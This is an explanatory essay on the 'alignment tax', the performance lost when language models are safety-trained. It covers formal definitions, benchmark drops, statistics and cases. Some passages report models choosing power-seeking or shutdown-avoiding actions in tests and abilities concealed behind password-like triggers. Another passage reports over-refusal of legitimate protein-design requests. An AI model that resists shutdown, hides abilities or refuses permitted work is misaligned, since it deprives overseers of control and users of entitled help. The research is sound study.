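# The alignment tax as a measurable quantity: benchmark drops and formal definitions

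## What the alignment tax is and why it had no formula

The alignment tax, which some authors call the "safety tax", is the disadvantage of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. Here, "aligned" means that the system behaves as its developers intend, which for current language models includes refusing to help with violence or crime. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the discussion of risks from AI, counts extra money, developer time and compute as part of the tax, as well as lower performance.

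Developers care about the size of the alignment tax because they can choose not to align their models. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, thought that in a competitive market "even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive", since customers of language models can easily switch to another supplier. A figure like 10% depends on how the tax is measured. Most papers subtract one test score from another. Others count extra resources, draw a trade-off curve or measure an angle between directions inside the model, and these methods can give different answers for the same models.

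### How developers build and test a language model

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers then train it further. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the aim of this second stage as outputs that are helpful, honest and harmless. That aim combines helpfulness and safety, which a measure of the tax may need to separate. Training a model to follow instructions, with no safety training, produces a helpful-only model. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave as its developers intend.

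A common method for both is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt, a second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Developers measure the effects of the training with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A maths benchmark measures the share of questions a model answers correctly, and a safety benchmark may measure the share of harmful requests it complies with.

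### From development time to a "tax"

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the term. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017; full text on the Alignment Forum) described it as extra time needed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. It compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky proposes that the careful project takes at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The careful project would therefore need at least three years if the reckless one needed two, and at least twelve if it needed ten.

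Much of the support for Yudkowsky's argument comes from other kinds of engineering. For example, NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at a hundred times the usual cost per line. Yudkowsky also lists work that a careful AI project would have to do, such as building tools to monitor the system and having people approve its major steps. He expects any serious plan to include a similar list, even if the items differ. He does not use the word "tax" here. He compares the total calendar time of two hypothetical projects.

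The term spread through a talk that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave at EA Global 2019, a conference of the effective altruism movement. He posted the slides that October in *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019). The main slide divides the problem of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects. In a comment below the post, Rohin Shah described the alignment tax as "extra technical cost for safety" and noted that Christiano had applied it only to alignment. The essay *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* also credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Christiano with popularising the term. Christiano was interested in what to do about the tax. According to the EA Forum's summary of his view, one can either find ways to pay it, for instance by helping competing groups agree that they all will, or reduce it by making the algorithms easier to align.

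LessWrong's wiki describes two limiting cases, No Tax and Max Tax. With no tax, aligning a system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning it loses all performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* instead describes the hopeless case as an infinite tax, where no amount of extra work makes the system safe. Both versions describe the same predicament, but on different scales, since lost performance can't exceed 100% and extra work has no upper limit.

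The lower limit is also disputed. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) disagrees with the wiki that No Tax is the best case, because alignment work might make a system more capable, which would make the tax negative. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) excludes that possibility by defining the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". Experiments can settle whether safety training always lowers performance, so a definition that assumes the answer is of little use for measuring the tax.

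### Young's claim that no formal definition existed

Robin Young wrote in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (February 2026) that the tax "is widely discussed but has not been formally characterized". Young then defined it mathematically, using the angle between directions in a model's internal activations.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Leike had already proposed a formula in 2022 that expresses lost performance as the percentage of extra compute needed to recover it. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) had modeled economic competition between AI developers, with one parameter that sets the size of the safety tax. One of the three wrote in a summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that the model serves to "formalize the idea of a safety tax". In the same month as Young's paper, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*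 (2026) expressed the everyday practice as an equation, defining the tax as the pretrained model's score on an evaluation suite minus the safety-trained model's score on the same suite.

Leike's formula and the score difference let a researcher measure the tax once both models exist, but they imply nothing about how large it has to be or how it changes as one asks for more safety. The economic model has implications for how developers divide their spending, but it assumes the size of the tax rather than deriving it. Young wanted a definition in terms of the AI model's internals from which theorems about the trade-off would follow.

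Even there Young had predecessors. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved theorems about steering, a technique that adds a chosen vector to the numbers a model computes at each layer while it runs. They measured alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, which gives a value *B* between −1 and +1. If *r* is the strength of the added vector and *B*₀ the alignment without it, their first theorem is

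$$B(r) \ge \tanh\big(\Delta\lambda\, r + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\big).$$

Here Δ is the margin by which the added vector separates aligned from misaligned answers in the last layer, and λ is a constant of the model. Helpfulness, in their second theorem, is the probability *P* of a correct answer to an ordinary question. With *P*₀ for its value without steering and the remaining constants gathered into *a* and *c*, the theorem gives an upper bound that holds with high probability:

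$$P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,a\,(1 + c\,r^2)}.$$

The two bounds have different shapes. The alignment bound at first rises in proportion to *r*, because steering pushes directly towards aligned answers. Steering's effect on an unrelated question resembles random noise, making some wrong answers more likely and others less likely, so the effects proportional to *r* tend to cancel, leaving a loss proportional to *r*². With the illustrative values Δλ = 1, *B*₀ = −0.5, *P*₀ = 0.7, *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the guaranteed alignment rises from −0.5 at *r* = 0 to about 0.42 at *r* = 1, while the ceiling on helpfulness falls from 0.70 to 0.68. At *r* = 3, alignment is close to its maximum and the ceiling on helpfulness has fallen to 0.55.

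That is in effect a theorem about the alignment tax, though not under that name, and it came two years before Young's paper. It rests on strong assumptions, including that a flat boundary separates aligned from misaligned answers inside the model and that the side effects are random. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) also derived theoretical limits, but for the opposite problem, the safety a model loses when developers fine-tune it for another task.

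Young's claim therefore seems to hold only in a narrow form. The paper's new contribution is to define the tax itself as a single number computed from the model's internals, and to derive theorems from that definition. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) had already pointed to the gap in a section on how poorly researchers understand trade-offs between safety and performance. It argued that a precise characterisation would help both AI designers and the policymakers who set safety standards. Four months after Young's paper, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) still described the tax as "a family of trade-offs" and found that the available studies measure distinct aspects of it.

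### Why a formula was slow to come

The people who first used the term were discussing strategy, specifically whether developers would choose aligned systems when unaligned ones were also available. To answer that, they often needed to know only whether the tax was small or ruinous. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, could separate performance, cost and date as ways an aligned system might lose to an unaligned one without quantifying any of them. There was also little to measure at that stage. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* argues that the true cost of safety becomes clear only in retrospect, and perhaps not even then. A precaution against a bad failure that occurs in 1% of cases is worth having, but it looks like wasted money in the other 99%.

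A harder problem is that neither safety nor capability has a standard unit. Ten points on an easy test and ten points on a hard one are different amounts of ability, and neither can be converted into a fall in the share of harmful requests that a model answers. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) left open whether natural measures exist and proposed measuring both safety and capability by their inputs, meaning the dollars or researcher-months one would expect to spend to reach a given level. With this shared unit, Cotton-Barratt notes, a constant tax becomes a constant ratio between the two. But the method requires estimating how much work each level takes, which is largely guesswork for systems that do not exist yet.

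The definition also requires an unaligned alternative for comparison, which developers often never build. A company that plans to sell a safe assistant has no commercial reason to finish an equally polished unsafe one. The base model is usually available, but it differs from the assistant in far more than safety. With some newer methods, even the base model is partly a product of alignment work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining data to make the model better aligned from the start, so a clean comparison would require pretraining a second model without that text. The same paper would judge a technique's safety tax partly by how complicated it is to implement, which benchmarks don't measure.

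Finally, most researchers could do without a theory. To show that a new training method reduces performance less than the old one, they could apply both to the same starting model and compare the scores. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the effect and demonstrated it this way in *Safety Tax*. Training a model to reason made it less safe, and later safety training restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) likewise counts any drop in reasoning performance from the starting model as the tax, and counts no tax if performance holds steady or improves.

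### An invented example

This small example uses invented numbers to compare the definitions on equal terms. A developer tests four models on 1,000 maths questions and a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Maths questions answered correctly | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 60% |
| Helpful-only model | 74% | 80% |
| Safe model A | 66% | 5% |
| Safe model B | 69% | 5% |

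The table lists both capability and safety for each model, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) does for real models. That paper's results show why both measurements are needed. A fine-tuning method designed to preserve safety made the Llama models in the study safer but consistently less capable, while one Qwen model lost both safety and accuracy on one of the datasets.

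In the invented table, the helpful-only model complies with more harmful requests than the base model because it has learned to do whatever users ask. The two safe models were trained with different methods but reach the same safety level, compliance with at most 5% of harmful requests, so the gap of 30 maths questions between them reflects the method rather than a difference in safety on this test. It is less clear how much either safe model has lost, because the developer could use either the base model or the helpful-only model as the unaligned alternative, and the helpful-only model answers 40 more questions correctly.

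## The tax as a drop in benchmark scores

In symbols, the score difference that *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* takes as its definition of the tax is

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}}).$$

Here θ_pre is the pretrained model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and θ_safe is the parameters after safety training. *D*_eval is a fixed set of tests, and Φ is the score on it. In the invented example, the base model answers 70% of the maths questions correctly and safe model A answers 66%, so model A's benchmark drop is 4 points. Model B's is 1 point. A safe model that scored 74% would have a drop of −4 points, a negative tax.

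### Whether a gain counts

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, count only losses. They study reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Let *J*(θ) be a model's average score on harmless problems in areas such as maths, coding and logic, with θ₀ for the model before safety training and θ for the model after it. The tax is then

$$T = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big).$$

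Model A's tax is still 4 points, but a safe model scoring 74% now has a tax of zero, the same as one scoring 70%. Setting gains to zero can also distort an average over repeated runs. Suppose safety training has no real effect on ability, and one run scores 2 points above the starting model while another scores 2 points below. The differences average to zero, but the taxes are 0 and 2, which average to 1 point.

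Because Sun and colleagues train on safety data and reasoning data together, they also define a tax for a single training step. At each step, the training program computes a gradient for each kind of data, which is the direction of parameter change that increases the error fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. Write *g*_s for the safety gradient, *g*_r for the reasoning gradient, η for the step size and β for the weight of the reasoning data. The per-step tax is the reasoning score after a step on reasoning data alone, minus the score after the joint step:

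$$J(\theta - \eta\beta g_r) - J(\theta - \eta\beta g_r - \eta g_s) \approx -\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle.$$

The inner product ⟨*g*_s, *g*_r⟩ of the safety and reasoning gradients is positive when they point in broadly the same direction and negative when they conflict. With a learning rate η = 0.01 and an inner product of −0.6, including the safety data in that step lowers the reasoning score by about 0.006. The SAVeR² training method subtracts from *g*_s the part that opposes *g*_r. This brings the inner product to zero and removes the drop, apart from a smaller error that grows with η².

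*SAVeR²* defines the tax in two ways. The overall tax compares the model after joint training with the model at the start, while the tax at each step compares joint training with training on reasoning data alone. A model that reasons better after joint training has an overall tax of zero, but it may still have a tax at every step if reasoning data alone would have improved it more.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines the tax in a way that makes a loss inevitable. It traces the trade-off back to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to withstand deliberately misleading changes to the images. Its evidence for language models includes *Safety Tax*, which found only that "there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when developers train a model to reason first and to be safe afterwards. A different order or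 method might avoid the trade-off.

### From two models to one number

A measurement compares two checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in its training. The formula in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* starts from the pretrained model, but the paper's experiments start from the "Instruct" versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which Meta and Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The experiments therefore measure only the drop in scores from further training on 10,000 safety examples, not anything the models lost or gained earlier.

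The researchers then choose the tests. This paper uses four for safety and six for general capability. One of its training methods is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It affected Qwen's six capability scores very unevenly:

| Test | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | 77.55 | 69.48 | 8.07 |
| IFEval (obeying explicit instructions) | 64.33 | 57.30 | 7.03 |
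| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.79 | 2.54 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 73.50 | 72.00 | 1.50 |
| HHH (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) | 88.77 | 88.34 | 0.43 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.18 | 34.18 | 0.00 |
| Average | 56.94 | 53.68 | 3.26 |

The size of the tax depended on what was tested, with no drop on science questions and a 7-point drop on instruction-following.

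The average also depends on whether changes are measured in points or percentages. On SimpleQA the model lost only 2.5 points, but that was 76% of its correct answers. The paper's summary figure for this model is a gain of 33.91%, because it averages the percentage changes on all ten tests, including the four for safety. On one safety test the score rose from 16.0 to 64.2, an increase of about 300%, which outweighs every loss in the table. The researchers warn readers to interpret the summary figure together with the individual scores. Under their formula, the tax is the drop of 3.26 points.

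Benchmark scores also depend on how the test is worded. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt begins with some solved examples. *Alignment Pretraining* used no examples for MMLU and 25 for a set of easy science questions. The researchers chose the settings that worked best for their models as a group and used them for every model, so that none had the advantage of a better prompt.

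Finally, a small drop may be due to chance. The base model and model A in the invented example answered the same 1,000 maths questions, so the developer can compare their answers question by question. Suppose model A gets 70 questions wrong that the base model got right, and gets 30 right that the base model got wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point drop is then roughly 2 to 6 points. If each model had answered a different random set of 1,000 questions, the interval would be wider, from about 0 to 8 points.

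### InstructGPT's regressions

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the alignment tax in language models, in 2021. The best-known early measurements came a year later from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 and found that it did worse on several public tests. They then trained another version, which they called InstructGPT, that combined RLHF with continued next-token prediction on pretraining text.

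The table gives their results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. In SQuAD and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and in RTE, it judges whether one statement follows from another. HellaSwag and RTE scores are percentages of correct answers. Scores on the other tests measure overlap with a reference answer or translation.

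| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
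| HellaSwag | few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | zero-shot | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| RTE | few-shot | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

RLHF alone lowered the model's scores by about 18 to 21 points on SQuAD and 13 to 15 on translation. Its score on RTE rose, so the tax on that test was negative. Adding pretraining text to the training reversed the loss on HellaSwag and recovered most of the loss on translation.

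On DROP, the remedy could fairly be called a success or a failure, depending on whether the prompt includes solved examples. With examples, RLHF lowered the score by 7.5 points and the pretraining text recovered 5.6 of them. Without examples, RLHF lowered it by 14.5 points and the pretraining text recovered only 2.2.

The remedy works by adding a term to the quantity that training maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big].$$

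The first part rewards an answer *y* to a prompt *x* according to the predicted human preference *r*. It also penalises the model π for assigning answers probabilities far from those assigned by its starting point π₀, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The last term rewards the model for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text, and γ sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of raising β to keep the model closer to π₀. In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even 100 times the usual β did not restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it greatly lowered predicted preference. A large enough γ restored both scores with little loss in predicted preference, but mixing in pretraining text doubled the training time in their chosen set-up.

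InstructGPT is an odd first example of a tax on safety. The people who judged its answers during training prioritized helpfulness, and the finished model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, so it was closer to a helpful-only model than to a safety-trained one. The drops in the table came from teaching GPT-3 to give the answers that people preferred, and they are little evidence of how much teaching a model to refuse would lower its scores.

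### Safety training for reasoning models

The experiments in *Safety Tax* come closer to measuring how much training a model to refuse lowers its benchmark scores. The researchers started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that others had built from an instruction-tuned Qwen model. They trained it separately on two safety datasets, making five passes over 1,000 examples each time. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning before every refusal is the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the examples contain long reasoning about the request before the refusal. To measure safety, the researchers asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and had a separate moderation model judge the answers.

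| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1 before safety training | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |

Benchmark scores fell by an average of 7.1 points with SafeChain and 30.9 with DirectRefusal. The two drops came with different gains in safety, because DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers while SafeChain only halved them.

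The averages give each test equal weight, although AIME 2024, a maths competition, has only 30 problems. SafeChain's fall from 40% to 30% on AIME is a difference of three problems, but accounts for almost half of the method's average drop. If every question counted equally, including the 198 in GPQA and 500 in MATH500, SafeChain's drop would shrink to 5.2 points and DirectRefusal's would grow to 36.8. Both methods clearly lower scores under either weighting, but the gap between them depends on the weights.

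The choice of checkpoint matters even more here. The SafeChain model scores 15.6 points better than the original Qwen model because reasoning training added more points than safety training removed. The researchers subtract from the reasoning model's score to isolate the effect of safety training. A customer deciding whether to replace the original Qwen model with the SafeChain model would subtract from Qwen's score instead.

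Tests on two more reasoning models gave less consistent results. DirectRefusal again made both much safer, and each lost about 15 points on GPQA. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The researchers suggest that the loss may have been small because SafeChain's reasoning came from a closely related DeepSeek model. LIMO-32B lost 8 points with SafeChain, but "tax" hardly describes this loss because the model became no safer, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

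It is uncertain why DirectRefusal lowers benchmark scores so much. Its very short reasoning could teach a model to stop thinking too soon, but brevity alone is probably not the explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. The fixed sentence may matter more. *Safety Tax* used only supervised fine-tuning for its safety training and leaves open whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

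### Alignment during pretraining

Measuring the tax of alignment work done during pretraining requires an otherwise identical model trained without it. *Alignment Pretraining* compares two such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. One also learned from synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the data, in which AI systems face high-stakes situations and behave well. Both models then went through the same further training, including some ordinary safety training. The measured tax is therefore the drop in benchmark scores from adding the documents, and it excludes any drop from the shared safety training.

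To measure alignment, the researchers described situations to the models and offered two actions, one misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. After all the training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the main set of questions, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents.

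The researchers report that average performance on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 points, depending on when they added the documents. The largest drop, from 0.49 to 0.45, came from adding them throughout pretraining, though it is about 4.6 points when calculated from the separate scores in their table. Most of that drop came from ARC-Easy (simple science questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), which each fell by 11 points. PIQA offers two choices per question, so the new score of 55% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Instruction-following did not change.

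Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining reduced the average drop to about 2 points but changed which abilities suffered. ARC-Easy fell by only 2 points, while MMLU fell by 6, compared with 2 when the documents appeared throughout pretraining. The researchers conclude that the safety tax is minimal, which is a reasonable summary of the averages, though a developer who needed a model for the tasks in PIQA or MMLU might disagree.

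It is also uncertain how much of the drop the alignment content caused. The creators of the ordinary training text had tuned it to raise scores on several of these tests, so the researchers suspect that adding almost any other text might lower them. The changed order of the data may also have mattered. A third model trained with the same amount of unrelated synthetic text would help separate these effects. Repeated runs would show how much scores vary by chance, but each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, which put repeats beyond the researchers' budget.

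### The case for subtracting scores

When alignment takes place after pretraining, measuring the tax takes little compute. The two safety training runs on s1.1 in *Safety Tax* took about 10 and 15 minutes on eight H200 chips, and the paper tested reasoning with a free, public suite of benchmarks. The starting models and both safety datasets are also public, so others can repeat the work and challenge it. Public data and benchmarks have already made it possible to compare two conflicting results, which would have been much harder with two rival theories of the tax. *SafeChain* had reported that its dataset made models safer and even improved their reasoning on some tests, but *Safety Tax* tried a sample of the same data on other models and found that their reasoning got worse.

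A score difference also reflects every cause of a loss, including causes nobody has identified. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes that safety training interferes with parameters that support other abilities, but accepts that poor data, badly calibrated refusals and training settings can also contribute. A theory that covers only one cause may tell us more about that cause than a score difference does, but still give the wrong total loss.

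The strongest argument for defining the tax as a drop in scores is that the scores measure something users pay for. A customer who needs translations will notice if they get worse, whatever has happened inside the model. The formula also doesn't require academic benchmarks, which often differ from what customers do. When Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from OpenAI's own customers, human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so InstructGPT's alignment tax was negative by that test.

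Subtraction is especially good for comparing training methods, because the difference between two models' drops is the same whichever unaligned model is used. In the invented example, safe model A scores 4 points below the base model and 8 below the helpful-only model, while safe model B scores 1 point and 5 points below them. Model A's drop is 3 points larger in both cases, so the developer can prefer B's training method without deciding which unaligned model is the right comparison.

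## What before-and-after scores leave out

A drop in benchmark scores can mislead in six ways. Better experiments can correct three of them by showing whether the drop is larger than chance would produce, whether other abilities also suffered, and whether a seemingly lost ability is still present in the model. The other three problems come from the definition, which doesn't specify which unaligned model to subtract from, doesn't count the safety gained, and needs some way to weigh one test against another.

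### Noise

Safe model A's 4-point drop in the invented example would vary a little with a different set of 1,000 maths questions. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. If the developer treats the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{1000} + \frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{1000}} \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point drop then runs from −0.1 to 8.1, so it just includes zero.

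A paired comparison, question by question, gives a smaller error because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Suppose model A gets 60 questions wrong that the base model got right, and 20 right that the base model got wrong. With *b* questions lost, *c* gained and *n* in total, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{80 - 1.6}}{1000} \approx 0.009,$$

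or 0.9 points, and the interval narrows to between 2.3 and 5.7. Losing 70 and gaining 30 would give the same drop with a slightly larger error, because more answers changed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing wherever practicable. It also recommends a correction for tests such as SQuAD and DROP, which ask several questions about one passage, since related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

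Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise from random word choice. In one of the paper's comparisons, comparing the models question by question left an error of about 4%, and averaging as well reduced it to 1 or 2%.

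*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a null test, in which researchers compare two samples of answers from the same model. There is no true difference between the samples, so a method that finds one is faulty. The paper also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. A claim that safety training did not lower scores needs a limit like this, because a noisy experiment can easily miss a real drop. If the developer would accept a change of up to 2 points and the standard error is 0.9, a conventional equivalence test supports the claim only when the measured change is within about half a point of zero.

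Such precautions are uncommon. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Published standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines understate them by 40 to 60%. If model A's standard error of 0.9 points were understated by 60%, the true value would be 2.2 points, and the developer could no longer rule out that the 4-point drop was due to chance.

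Counting only losses, as Sun and colleagues do, turns noise into an apparent tax even when safety training has no effect on ability. If the measured change varies around zero in a normal distribution with standard error σ, the average tax is

$$\int_0^\infty x\,\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

A developer would report an average tax of about 0.35 points where none exists if the error is the paired 0.9 points, and about 0.8 points if it is the unpaired 2.1. Repeating the experiment doesn't remove this bias, because the average settles at 0.4σ instead of zero.

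Lucky guesses cause a similar problem for Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, who report questions lost and questions gained as separate figures. Model A's would be 6% and 2%. On questions with two options, two models that guess at random would appear to differ by a loss of 25% and a gain of 25%. For questions with *k* options, Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the losses they expect from guessing,

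$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}}),$$

where *a*_pre and *a*_post are the shares of correct answers before and after training. The first factor estimates how many questions the original model guessed correctly, and the second is the share that the trained model gets wrong. If a score on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no questions are gained, the raw loss of 10% becomes 8%, though the paper's own worked example puts it at about 6%. The formula assumes that guesses before and after training are independent, which is doubtful for two versions of the same model.

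### Abilities that the tests miss

Safety training can make a model refuse legitimate requests, and a maths test is unlikely to reveal this because few of its questions would prompt a refusal. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that posed the same task for different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. On identical prompts, the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. In an automated research pipeline, a refusal can be worse than a poor answer because the pipeline stops when the model declines one step.

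Some of those refusals may be desirable, so a high rate is not necessarily a loss. Weidener and colleagues also measured how well each model distinguished the riskiest prompts from the benign ones, using Youden's J, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts.

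The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and their prompts cover one narrow field. They compared finished models with each other, not each model before and after safety training. They attribute the many refusals from Anthropic's models mainly to the route through which users access the models, not to the models' weights. If they are right, even a perfect comparison of two checkpoints would miss the refusals caused by the access route.

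Training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied this in Olmo 3, a model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The final reasoning version kept 38% of the base model's variety, and the final instruction-following version 34%. A third version, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept 93%.

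Part of the lost variety was no loss, because the base model's answers differed partly by being wrong in different ways. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the decline remained on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only 38% on MBPP, a programming test. In creative writing, a judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the stories had become far more alike. A developer who scored only the quality of each story would have found a large negative tax, an apparent improvement.

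*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar decline in Qwen3-14B. When each model answered the same question ten times, the base model's answers fell into 9.26 distinct groups on average, and the instruction-tuned model's fell into 3.58. Like the Olmo results, these figures cover instruction training as well as safety training, so they don't show how much variety safety training removes by itself.

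The evidence on ease of use is weaker. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) audited eleven alignment benchmarks. None scores whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one gives even partial credit for letting the user control how the model works. Models average 45.9% on *UXBench* (2026), which tests them on requests that often go wrong, compared with 69 to 84% on three widely used chat benchmarks. The models rank in broadly the same order, so the usual benchmarks may identify the better assistant but overstate how well it serves people.

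Even how people access a model affects its score. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) sent identical prompts to models through the programming interface that researchers use and through the chat website that most customers use. Scores through the programming interface were higher on average, though not always. None of these three studies compares a model before and after safety training, so they can't show whether the training makes a model harder to use.

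Researchers have begun to address this by adding more tests. Sun and colleagues, for example, report unnecessary refusals alongside reasoning scores. But no set of tests will cover everything users value, and a finding of no tax applies only to the abilities tested.

### Erased or suppressed

A model that starts getting a question wrong after safety training may have lost the ability to answer it, or may still have the ability but fail to use it. The score falls by the same amount either way. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reduce the tax, because a suppressed ability may be easy to restore.

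The simplest way to tell is to change the prompt. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an ability as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can recover it without changing the model's weights, and as erased if none can. The developer in the invented example could put some solved problems before each maths question. Both models need the same solved problems, since these might improve the base model too. If the base model then scored 72% and model A 71%, the gap would have shrunk from 4 points to 1, and most of the drop would have been suppression. On DROP, solved examples roughly halved GPT-3's loss from RLHF.

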